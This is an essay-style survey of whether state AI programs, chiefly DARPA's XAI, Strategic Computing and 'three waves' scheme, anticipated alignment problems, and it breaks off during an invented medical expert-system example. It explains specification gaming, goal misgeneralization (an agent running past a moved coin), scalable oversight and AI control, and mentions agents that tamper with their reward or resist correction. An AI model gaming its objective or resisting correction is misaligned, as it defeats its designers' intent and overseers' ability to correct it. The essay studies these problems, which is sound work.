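# Did Government AI Research Programs Anticipate or Neglect Alignment Problems?

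## State AI programs, the three waves and the alignment problems

Governments have funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, much of it through state AI programs. These programs have a stated goal, a budget and an end date, unlike general science funding, which mostly lets researchers choose their own subjects. The goals have changed with funders' views of what AI lacked. In the 1980s funders wanted machines that held the knowledge of human experts. By 2017 they wanted machines that could explain their outputs and handle situations nobody had prepared them for. DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, has funded AI throughout these changes. Its leaders also produced a widely repeated account of the field's history, in which AI moves through "three waves".

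The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Few researchers worked on it for most of this period. It became prominent in the late 2010s and the 2020s, as systems that learn from data grew more capable. People disagree about whether the state programs anticipated it. Several programs funded work on explanation, trust and reliability, which can now look like early alignment research. Whether it was depends on what the funders asked for and how strictly one defines anticipation.

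### How a DARPA program works

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years. Managers belong to offices, each led by a director. John Launchbury, a computer scientist who had founded a software security company, arrived as a program manager in July 2014 and became director of the Information Innovation Office in September 2015, according to the biography in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. As director, he set strategy, hired staff and worked with the managers on new programs.

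The manager first has to win approval for the idea. DARPA managers still answer a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the mid-1970s. The first question is what the researchers are trying to do, and the last is which "exams" would show that they had done it.

DARPA then publishes a solicitation, a call for proposals that states the problem, the measures of success and the schedule. Sometimes it asks for ideas beforehand. For AI Forge, its newest large AI program, DARPA (2026) posted a request for information on 1 June 2026, with program manager Matthew Marge as the contact and a deadline three weeks later. Companies and universities then compete for contracts. The winners work through phases with milestones, and DARPA can drop a team that misses them.

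The Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to make a model's outputs understandable to its users. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, by program manager Gunning, lists eleven teams and describes two kinds of test problem for them. In one, an analyst searches a mass of video and images for items of interest. In the other, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on simulated missions and then decides which tasks to give them next. Gunning proposed to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed better and trusted the system to the right degree. The proposed measures also included finding and correcting the system's errors, as "extra credit".

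Smaller efforts move faster. DARPA (2018) described a scheme in which researchers had 18 months to show that a new AI concept was feasible and could begin work within three months of the announcement.

DARPA spends almost all of its money this way. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director from 2012, said in October 2016 that about 200 programs could be running at once on a $3 billion budget (Naval Postgraduate School, 2016). Highnam (2018), then deputy director, said 92% of funding went to projects, with 67% going to industry and 17% to universities. A contractor has little reason to spend contract money on a problem that is in neither the solicitation nor the measures.

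The main state programs from 1982 to 2026 are these:

| Launched | Program | Funder | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Fifth Generation Computer Systems | Japan | Computers that draw logical inferences from large stores of knowledge |
| 1983 | Strategic Computing | United States (DARPA) | Machine intelligence for military uses, such as a driverless land vehicle and a pilot's assistant |
| 1983 | Alvey Programme | Britain | Advanced information technology, including "intelligent knowledge-based systems" |
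| 1984 | ESPRIT | European Community | Joint industrial research in information technology |
| 1986 | 863 Program | China | Catching up in selected high technologies, computing among them |
| 2005 | GALE | United States (DARPA) | Automatic translation and analysis of foreign speech and text |
| 2017 | Explainable AI (XAI) | United States (DARPA) | Models that users can understand, trust appropriately and manage |
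| 2017 | Lifelong Learning Machines | United States (DARPA) | Systems that keep improving while in use |
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | China | World leadership in AI by 2030 |
| 2018 | AI Next | United States (DARPA) | Machines that reason in context and act as partners |
| 2024 | Safeguarded AI | Britain (ARIA, a research agency) | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do |
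| 2025 | The Alignment Project | Britain (AI Security Institute) with partners | Research on alignment itself |
| 2026 | AI Forge | United States (DARPA and the National Science Foundation) | Interpretability, control and robustness to attack |

Two of the entries each cover many programs. China's 2017 plan is a national policy with many programs beneath it. DARPA described AI Next as a campaign of "more than $2 billion in new and existing programs", so an unknown part of that sum was money the agency was already spending. A planner in 1983 would have found the terms in the 2026 entry unfamiliar. DARPA's *AI Forge* page lists work on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), AI control (keeping a system within bounds even if it tries to misbehave) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the model).

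### The three waves

Prabhakar was using the three-wave scheme in public by 2 May 2016, when she said at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that DARPA was applying the first two waves of AI and investing in a third. She said third-wave machines would "explain themselves to us and tell us what their limitations are", build models of cause and effect, and carry what they had learned from one domain to another. Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016) reported the speech.

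The fullest early version of the three-wave scheme is Prabhakar's slide deck *Powerful But Limited*. The deck is undated, but the agenda in the National Academies' *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a keynote by Prabhakar under the same title on 12 December 2016. Launchbury gave his own version in a sixteen-minute video in early 2017. It is unclear which of them devised the scheme. The blog post *Three Waves of AI* (2016) is by an AI researcher who had heard it from Launchbury by September of that year.

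Both of them described the waves in nearly the same terms:

- Handcrafted knowledge, the first wave, covers systems whose rules engineers write down. The main example is the expert system, which reasons with rules that human specialists have supplied. Launchbury's everyday case was TurboTax, a tax program in which lawyers and accountants have turned the tax code into rules.
- Statistical learning, the second wave, covers systems that engineers train on large amounts of data. Launchbury called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids": layers of calculation that start out random and that training nudges toward the right answer, tens of thousands of times over.
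- Contextual adaptation, the third wave, was still mostly a hope. Its systems would build explanatory models of the world, and would learn and reason as they met new situations. A reader of handwriting, for example, would hold a model of how a hand moves across the page, and so would need one or two examples of a character where a second-wave system needs 50,000.

DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles provided the evidence for moving from rules to learning. In 2004 no vehicle finished the course or got further than eight miles. According to Prabhakar's slides, the vehicles followed their satellite waypoints accurately but missed real obstacles or detected imaginary ones. A year later, five vehicles finished using software that handled sensor data probabilistically.

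Prabhakar scored each wave on four abilities, and Launchbury, writing in Technica Curiosa, put the scores into words:

| Ability, as Prabhakar defined it | Handcrafted knowledge | Statistical learning | Contextual adaptation (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving "rich, complex and subtle information" | Poor | Very good | Perceives the world in terms of its own model |
| Learning "within an environment" | None | Very good | Learns how to structure the model |
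| Abstracting "to create new meanings" | None | Nothing new | "May even start" to abstract |
| Reasoning "to plan and to decide" | Very good, in narrow domains | Minimal | Uses the model to reason and decide |

A reader commenting on the blog post *DARPA Three Waves of AI* (2017) noticed that even the slide's forecast for the third wave gave it only a modest score for abstraction.

None of the four scores measured whether a system's goals were the intended ones. This gap follows from the definition at the start of Prabhakar's slides, where intelligence is "an ability to process information". The scheme mentions goals only under reasoning, as what a system plans toward, and takes them as given. Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) makes the same assumption when it summarizes reasoning as "making correct decisions about best answers".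 The scheme had no way to specify whose standard determined what was correct. A machine could earn full marks on all four abilities and still pursue the wrong goal, and those abilities would make it better at doing so.

DARPA's other lists from these years have the same gap. When DARPA launched AI Next, it faulted second-wave systems for needing a lot of good data, failing to adapt to change, offering few performance guarantees and being unable to explain their results. Gunning's closing slide listed remaining challenges for AI, from one-shot learning to common sense, but did not include wrong goals. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), a history of DARPA's work in that field, does mention goals, but as an ability to acquire, stating that an intelligent machine should be able to "formulate goals". Highnam (2019) told the Senate that without common sense AI systems would remain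 "powerful but limited tools that require human inputs to function", treating the need for human input as a shortcoming, whereas an alignment researcher might well want to keep it.

A missing score in a slide deck for a general audience is weak evidence of what an agency thought. Prabhakar had plainly considered how far to rely on machines. In the May speech she said she had trouble imagining a future in which a machine would "tell us what the right thing is to do", and she wanted DARPA to be clear about where the technology was "not really ready for us to trust it". Her example was software that mistook the toothbrush in a picture of a baby for a baseball bat. That is an error of perception, as are most of the failures in her slides and Launchbury's.

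Expertise on the subject was also available. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, sat on the security panel at the National Academies a few hours before Prabhakar's keynote. That February, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) had given examples of research that would help society gain from AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

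### The labels came later

Nobody in 1983 called their work "first wave". The managers of Strategic Computing thought they were building the next generation of computing and had no reason to see their rules as an early stage of anything. DARPA sorted its past into waves more than thirty years later. Gunning's slides, which date from late 2017 at the earliest, include a chart that sets the agency's programs since the 1960s, including Strategic Computing, against the three waves. The page for DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* uses quotation marks when it applies the phrase "first wave" to the old expert systems.

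DARPA's labels for the waves changed as it used them. Gunning called handcrafted knowledge "symbolic reasoning", and a year later Highnam called statistical learning "machine learning" and contextual adaptation "contextual reasoning". *Three Waves of AI*, written by a co-founder of a continual-learning company, calls the third wave "continual learning" and notes that researchers had not settled on a name. It comes closer to discussing goals than DARPA's versions did. It says that second-wave systems work on well-defined tasks such as maximizing a reward, whereas third-wave systems would act partly on "intrinsic goals" that come with the wish to learn, but it does not discuss whether people would like the results.

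The waves also make poor historical periods. Highnam assigned the first to the 1960s through the 1980s and the second to the 1990s onward. Yet Gunning credited DARPA's Speech Understanding Research with the first use of hidden Markov models, a statistical technique, and Prabhakar's slides date that program to 1971. Launchbury also described first-wave methods as "still hot" and credited them for DARPA's 2016 contest in automated cybersecurity. It is safer to treat the waves as three kinds of technique and as evidence of what DARPA's leaders thought in 2016, though they are very weak evidence of what anyone had in mind in 1983.

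### The alignment problems

Goal misspecification occurs when the goal written into a system differs from the one its designers intended. A city that wants safer streets but tells its police to reduce reported accidents has misspecified its goal, even before anyone acts on it. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

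Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, a call-center worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls closed can earn it by hanging up on everyone with a difficult problem, despite understanding what the company wants.

In goal misgeneralization, the training objective is correct, but the system learns another goal that happened to match it in training and pursues that goal competently in new situations. Suppose an owner rewards a dog for coming when called, and always has a treat in hand. The dog may learn to go to whoever is holding food. At home nobody can tell the difference, but in the park the owner calls and the dog runs to a stranger with a sandwich. The problem is the dog's goal rather than its ability, since it finds the stranger without trouble.

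Suppose U is what the designers want, R is the objective they give the system, and G is the goal the system ends up pursuing. Misspecification means that R differs from U. Specification gaming is behavior that scores high on R and low on U. In goal misgeneralization, R matches U, and G agrees with both in every training situation but departs from them elsewhere. Rewriting R can fix misspecification but not goal misgeneralization, because in that case R is already right. Goal misgeneralization requires more varied training, or some way of finding out what G is before the system faces new situations.

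Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably when their work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. For example, a publisher might commission a long translation from a language nobody in the office reads. The publisher can hire a second translator to turn a few random pages back into English, or ask two translators to criticize each other's drafts. Both methods let people judge work they could not have done themselves, but both can fail if the translators share a blind spot or collude.

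The type of system limits which of these failures can occur. An expert system runs on rules that people wrote. Those rules can encode the wrong goal, but the system isn't trained, so it can't learn a different one. It is therefore fair to expect programs on learning systems to have considered goal misgeneralization, but not the expert-systems programs of the 1980s.

### What counts as anticipation

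"Anticipated" can mean anything from a remark in a preface to a decade of funded work. Four questions make it more exact:

1. Did anyone in the program name the problem? The words do not matter. A document passes if it describes a system that works well toward a goal nobody intended. The words "trust" and "safety" are not enough on their own.
2. Did the program fund work on it? A topic in a solicitation counts, and so does a contract. A worried sentence in a plan costs nothing.
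3. Did the research method fit the problem? To detect a wrong goal, an experiment has to put the system where the intended goal and its rivals call for different behavior. A test in which they coincide will pass a misaligned system every time.
4. Did anyone later use the result to align or oversee an AI system?

The fourth question measures consequences more than foresight, because good research can go unread and a program with other aims can turn out to be useful by luck. A program that passes only the first question gave a warning, while one that passes only the fourth contributed without foreseeing anything. The strong claim that a government anticipated an alignment problem requires passing at least the first three.

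This strictness is needed because someone who already knows which problems became important will find precursors to some of them if they look. Using Prabhakar's figure of 200 programs at a time, suppose purely for illustration that each has an independent 1% chance of containing a passage that resembles a later alignment problem by accident. The probability of at least one accidental match is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Loose wording makes such matches even more likely. In a reply under the post *DARPA Three Waves of AI*, one commenter wrote that the third wave was "bound to work, if only because the concept is drawn so loosely". The same looseness makes it easy to credit the third wave with having foreseen whatever came next.

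Launchbury discussed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that talked with people on Twitter in 2016. Users flooded it with offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Launchbury observed that the bot had been "very successful at reflecting what it was receiving". A reader in 2026 can hardly avoid seeing a misspecified goal there, since the system did what its makers had built it to do and they hated the result. Launchbury's lesson, as given in Technica Curiosa, was that "skewed training data creates maladaptation" and that engineers should be careful about what data a learning system gets. The example fails the first test because the incident fits the alignment problem but he diagnosed a different one.

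A passage is evidence of foresight only to the extent that it is more probable if its writer foresaw the problem of wrong goals than if the writer did not. Every military buyer wants equipment that soldiers can trust, so a line about trust is about equally probable either way and is very weak evidence. A line about a machine that meets its written objective but defeats its purpose would be much stronger evidence.

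Hindsight can also lead to judgments that are too harsh. The name "goal misgeneralization" came into use only in the early 2020s, so a search for the phrase would make every earlier program look negligent. The standard can be higher for misspecification, because Wiener's warning appeared in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, 23 years before Strategic Computing began.

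## Four answers to the question

Hardly anyone has argued in print about whether government AI programs anticipated alignment problems. Program managers talk about their own programs, critics of AI research usually write about the whole field, and histories of alignment research mostly leave governments out until the 2020s. These sources support four answers, though nobody fully holds any of them.

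### The programs anticipated the problems

1. DARPA paid for research on explaining learning systems, defending them against attack and proving things about their behavior before industry cared much about any of it.
2. Explanation, robustness and assurance make up a large part of what people now call AI safety and alignment.
3. DARPA started this work because its managers expected learning systems to fail the people who relied on them.
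4. Therefore the programs anticipated the alignment problems.

Matt Turek comes closest to holding this view. Turek ran XAI in its last years and later became deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Turek recalled that "explainable AI" was not really an established term when the program began. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, said DARPA had recognized the problem before people had a word for it, and Turek agreed. They meant the problem of opacity, that people could not look inside a neural network and see why it gave a particular answer. Neither mentioned wrong goals in that exchange.

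Turek also explained why DARPA might take up a problem early. Its managers ask what will happen in five or ten years if the agency does nothing, and they look for military needs that industry has no commercial reason to meet. Turek's other examples included GARD, a program on defenses against images doctored to fool a classifier, and Assured Autonomy, which sought mathematical guarantees about machines that learn.

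Outside scholars support the claim that DARPA was early. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy in Europe, the United States and Britain, credits DARPA's 2016 solicitation with starting the first explainable AI research program. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists XAI, GARD, and programs on systems that can assess the limits of their own competence and systems that can handle novelty as groundwork for more robust computing.

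The weak point is the step from robustness to alignment. The best support for that step comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), who examined in *AI Safety for Everyone* whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk. They searched two indexes of published papers up to November 2023, followed citations from eleven influential works, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the next largest with lack of monitoring, a group that includes work on explainable AI. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", covered agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. If they are right, DARPA's robustness programs were in the mainstream of safety research.

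But the size of each group depends partly on the search. The query matched AI papers containing a word that begins with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is an everyday word in statistics. The categories are also broad. The two highly cited examples under "system misspecification" are about making a model forget some of its data and retraining a model quickly, which have little to do with an objective that differs from what its designers meant. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of alignment took place. Their review shows that people use "AI safety" for many things, but it doesn't show that robustness and wrong goals are the same problem. It also covers published papers rather than government programs.

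If this answer is right, solicitations from before the late 2010s should name the problem of wrong goals, and the programs' experiments should have been able to expose it. Early dates alone would not show that DARPA anticipated this problem.

### The programs neglected the problems

1. AI researchers build machines to achieve objectives that people supply, and they assume that those objectives are complete and correct.
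2. Outside games and puzzles, people can almost never state their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine does more damage with a wrong one.
3. State programs funded research on these terms and did not ask what would happen if the objective was wrong.
4. When others raised the question, researchers and officials dismissed it.
5. Therefore the programs neglected the alignment problems.

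Stuart Russell fully accepts the first two premises, but accepts the fourth only as it applies to researchers. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, because Russell criticizes the whole field of AI rather than government programs in particular.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the approach in the first premise the "standard model" and says it is also found in economics and control theory. Russell writes that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine could be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, "but we continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective". That assumption is reasonable for chess, but a system that recommends medical treatments starts without information about how a given patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one. Russell concludes that the standard model, "despite all its achievements, is a mistake".

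Russell's alternative is a machine that starts out unsure what people want and learns it from their behavior. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the machine lets the user stop it first, and the user knows which case holds, the bad outcome is worth 0 instead of −20 and the average rises to 8. In general, for an action of uncertain value *u*, E[max(*u*, 0)] is never less than max(E[*u*], 0), so letting an informed user decide never lowers the expected value. A machine that is certain of its objective expects no gain from waiting. The advantage also shrinks if the user judges badly.

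In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng published a method for inferring objectives from behavior, so later programs could have asked for machines that learn what their users want. A solicitation that asked for such machines because of the danger of giving them wrong objectives would count heavily against the neglect argument.

The main source for the dismissal premise is Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Ng had compared concern about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The panel for AI100, a long-running study of AI, had written in a report that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell replied that if astronomers saw an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. These examples are good evidence that some prominent researchers dismissed the concern, but Ng and the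 AI100 panel did not speak for funding agencies.

Taking goals as given also has an innocent explanation. In a military program, commanders and requirements officers decide what a system is for, and researchers work on how to achieve it. Prabhakar's scheme might lack a score for goals because of that division of labor. But the division works only if the requirements capture what the commanders want, and Russell disputes that assumption.

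If the neglect argument is right, we would expect solicitations that don't mention wrong goals, no experiments in which the stated goal differs from the intended one, and planning documents that set advanced AI aside. But a careless search can miss relevant evidence, so one clear counterexample from a large program should count for more than a dozen documents that never raise the subject.

### The programs saw the symptoms and funded the wrong remedy

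1. DARPA's managers saw that learning systems were opaque and failed in ways that users could not predict.
2. They treated this as a problem between the user and the machine, and paid for explanations that would lead users to trust it to the right degree.
3. A system with a wrong goal can pass tests of explanation and trust as long as the wrong goal and the intended one lead to the same behavior in those tests.
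4. Alignment required checks on what the system was pursuing, which the programs did not fund.
5. Therefore the programs steered research toward the wrong remedy.

This answer is the most heavily reconstructed of the four. Allen came close to it in the CSIS interview when he said that language models can produce explanations that often bear no resemblance to the actual cause of their answers, so the real problem is getting a *true* explanation. Turek replied that people also make up their reasons afterwards, then turned to the subject of trust. People whose first experiences with a system go well tend to trust it too much, so Turek wanted to design those experiences to correct for this, which would change the user but not the system.

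*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), strongly supports the third premise. It describes an experiment on goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned to run through obstacle courses to a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Someone who had watched only the training levels could have predicted every move and trusted the agent completely.

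*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) suggests one possible reason an agency might notice a flaw and still miss what lay behind it. The researchers assembled 7,187 documents from US defense solicitations issued between 2007 and 2023 and found a recurring pattern they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which an agency praises a technology's progress, admits a remaining problem and uses that problem to justify further funding. An agency working this way can acknowledge flaws for years without asking whether it has the right objective. However, the paper is about the ethics of military research, and the researchers closely read selected documents without counting how often the caveat appears, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

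It goes too far to call user trust the wrong remedy in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the categories of AI safety research with real accidents. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the sky. The driver could have taken over but was not ready to, and federal investigators listed over-reliance on automation among the key causes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did. Neither car was pursuing a goal its designers had not intended. Drivers who better understood what the Tesla could not do might have been safer, and research on trust aims to produce that kind of understanding.

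Raji and Dobbe conclude more broadly that safety depends on ordinary engineering and on the organizations around a system. Their third case is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer center spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson's makers from getting patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead, and Watson's advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe classify this as a scalable oversight problem, but it looks more like a problem of poor substitute data.

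They also object to judging safety by the designer's intent, since a system can do what its designers want and still harm other people. Dobbe (2025) makes a related complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. If this criticism is right, a program could solve every alignment problem in the narrow sense and still leave out the people the system affects.

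If this answer is right, the record should show managers describing opaque and brittle systems, then funding interfaces and user studies. Gunning's proposed measures for XAI fit this fairly well, since they put users' satisfaction and trust ahead of correcting the system's errors. It would be strong evidence against this answer if a team had used explanations to catch a model relying on the wrong features, then checked that the fix worked.

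### The programs made little difference

1. Philosophers and independent writers raised the problem of unintended goals in advanced AI, and researchers, many of them at private laboratories, turned it into a technical agenda.
2. Private donors and AI companies paid for most of the early work.
3. The people who did it did not depend on the state programs for ideas, money or methods.
4. Therefore the programs made little difference to alignment research, whatever their managers foresaw.

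Several histories of the field accept the first premise and come close to accepting the second. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts with the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, moves on to a 2016 paper that defined a research agenda, and stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community that grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and attracted sizable donations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. These accounts give DARPA no part in the story, but they don't argue that it had none. They may leave it out because histories of a community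 tend to follow the people the community remembers.

Acknowledgments are better evidence, because researchers have to name their funders. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues thank the Google Brain team and report that one contributor, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a private nonprofit, and did some of the work as a contractor at OpenAI. They credit no government agency with support. This is only one paper, but anyone can check others the same way.

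*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a blog post based on 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, gives figures for the second premise. Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, spent $1.19 million on technical safety in 2015 and $81.7 million in 2021. It also gave $5.6 million to Russell's center at Berkeley. By the post's account, government funding overtook philanthropic funding only around 2023. Even the CNAS paper, which urges DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund alignment research, had support from Coefficient Giving.

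Some of the post's figures also count against this answer. Research attention to interpretability was about 37 times what its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, so philanthropic grants are very unlikely to have set that part of the agenda. Laboratories' spending on their own staff may have done so, but it isn't recorded as grants. The post also warns that its event counts reflect how thoroughly its author collected them.

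If the programs made little difference, early alignment papers should rarely cite their results or acknowledge their funding, and alignment work should not have changed course when a relevant program began or ended. Indirect influence is harder to rule out, because a paper's acknowledgments would not show that a researcher had trained on a DARPA contract before joining a private laboratory.

### Where the answers part

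This last argument concerns influence, so it can be true together with any of the other three. Those three cannot all be true of the same program. The main disagreements are these:

| | Anticipated | Neglected | Wrong remedy | Little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are explanation, robustness and assurance the same problems as alignment? | Largely | No | They share symptoms | Either way |
| Did words become money? | Yes, early | No | Yes, for work on users | Too late to matter |
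| Did the money move researchers? | Either way | Yes, or the neglect did no harm | Yes | No |
| Is military reliability alignment? | Largely | No | In part | Either way |

Whether the problems are the same depends partly on the definition of alignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a common definition covers a system's goals, values and behavior, but that in practice researchers work on behavior because they still don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. If alignment only means that a system behaves as intended, robustness is part of it almost by definition.

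Russell and colleagues made a more useful distinction in 2016 between verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity, which means making sure that the specification describes the right system. A proof that a drone will never leave its assigned zone is verification, and it still holds if someone drew the zone around the wrong village. Assurance research can count as work on goal misspecification only if it also dealt with validity.

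It can be hard to trace how discussion of a topic leads to funding. In 2023 about 200 people attended two DARPA workshops called AI Forward and produced some 800 ideas. "Human-AI alignment" was one of the three most popular technical themes. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), office director Kathleen Fisher said that the resulting papers had helped inform funding for short exploratory projects, and that the agency expected to launch three. She did not say that any of them would be about alignment. Alignment was already widely known by then, so even a large program would have come too late to count as anticipating the problem.

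On whether funding changes what researchers work on, Turek said that DARPA can create a research community where the military needs one. Widder and colleagues think that solicitations draw academics toward military priorities, but also that the technologies academics promise shape what the solicitations request. If so, a solicitation's wording is evidence of both what researchers already wanted to do and what the agency foresaw.

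CNAS treats military reliability as related to alignment but separate. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery was designed for the right goal but failed to achieve it, so better engineering could fix the problem. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets is different, because improving it makes it better at finding them. Research that prevents failures like the Patriot's counts as evidence of anticipating alignment problems only if its tests could also have detected the targeting system's flaw.

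## Did the expert-systems programs meet the problem of wrong goals?

The big state programs of the 1980s mostly took their machines' objectives as given, as we would expect if the neglect argument is right. But researchers working alongside them, some with military funding, encountered wrong goals several times and described them quite clearly.

### What the planners wanted

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. The planners wanted computers that would answer questions by drawing inferences from a large store of facts and rules. They set a target of between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, when existing machines managed tens of thousands. They also expected the new computers to raise office productivity, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. They measured the inference rate and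 trusted that raising it would bring these social benefits.

Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which was meant to keep British industry competitive. It was worth about £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom had recommended joint research on chips, software engineering, human-machine interfaces, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". One of the programme's large demonstration projects built expert systems for the social security department, whose benefit rules confused both claimants and staff.

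The American plan was much more specific. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) put the cost of the first five years at $600 million. Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020) puts the total for 1983 to 1993 at over $1 billion and says fear of the Japanese project made Congress willing to pay.

DARPA complained that existing computers were inflexible, and gave the example of a computer-controlled radar used in a recent conflict. The radar was supposed to track aircraft through any maneuver. The other side, which owned the same model, sent aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly fanned out in four directions. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four aircraft. Engineers needed several days to recreate the situation at home, rewrite the software and fly it out to the field.

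DARPA thought expert systems would solve this because people could inspect the rules and change them quickly. It wrote that older programs were "black boxes", while expert systems could "explain" the reasoning behind a decision. The plan also included research on better explanation, and DARPA expected users to discuss a system's recommendations with it aloud. The 1983 planners were therefore already making the complaint about opacity that later justified XAI.

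The programs measured progress by how many rules a system held and how fast it applied them, rather than by whether it had the right goals. Expert systems of the day held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. The driverless vehicle would need about 6,500 rules at 7,000 per second, and the system for managing a naval battle would need some 20,000 rules. DARPA also chose its speech benchmarks, such as a 10,000-word vocabulary in an office, with military applications in mind, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* recounts that a 1973 law barred DARPA from funding anything not directly related to military needs.

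DARPA left the objectives to people. Its vehicles would "accept high-level goal statements", and with machines doing more of the work, people would have more attention free "to define objectives and to render judgments". Russell's later description of the standard model fits this plan almost exactly.

One sentence in the plan comes closer to the problem of wrong goals. DARPA noted that commanders were worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when rules of engagement might change quickly. A vehicle that kept following the old rules would be pursuing a goal its commanders had dropped. But DARPA raised the worry while explaining why autonomous systems had been slow to arrive, and it proposed a more capable computer as the remedy.

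### How an expert system answers "why?"

MYCIN was the best-known expert system that could explain itself. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built it in the 1970s, largely with federal health-research grants, to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. One of the most familiar of its several hundred rules is roughly this: if the patient has bacteria in the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

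MYCIN worked backward from the question it had to answer:

1. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and collected every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal.
2. It took one of those rules and checked its conditions in order. If it did not yet know whether a condition held, it looked for other rules that could settle the matter and worked through those in the same way.
3. If no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor.
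4. When all the conditions held, it recorded the conclusion with its number, called a certainty factor. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, both positive, the combined factor was *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Evidence of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.
5. Once it had a list of likely organisms, it chose drugs to cover them.

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was working on, with the conditions it had already established and the one it still needed. A second WHY printed the rule one level higher, which needed the first rule's result. The command HOW listed the rules used to reach a conclusion.

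MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program printed the same rules it ran. Allen complains that language models' explanations often have nothing to do with the real cause of an answer, but this complaint does not apply to MYCIN.

### A faithful trace of harmful advice

A faithful explanation can still lead a doctor to hurt someone. Take an invented system for bladder infections with two rules:

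- If urination is painful and the urine test is positive, the patient has a bladder infection.
- If the patient has a bladder infection, is not pregnant and is not allergic to trimethoprim, recommend trimethoprim.

A woman of 45 comes in with painful urination and a positive test. The program asks whether she is pregnant. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints the second rule, which justifies the question. She is neither pregnant nor allergic, so the program recommends trimethoprim, and the HOW command lists both rules. These explanations are accurate, but the woman also takes methotrexate for arthritis. Both drugs interfere with the body's use of folate, and together they can stop her bone marrow from making blood cells. The program never asks about methotrexate because no rule mentions it.

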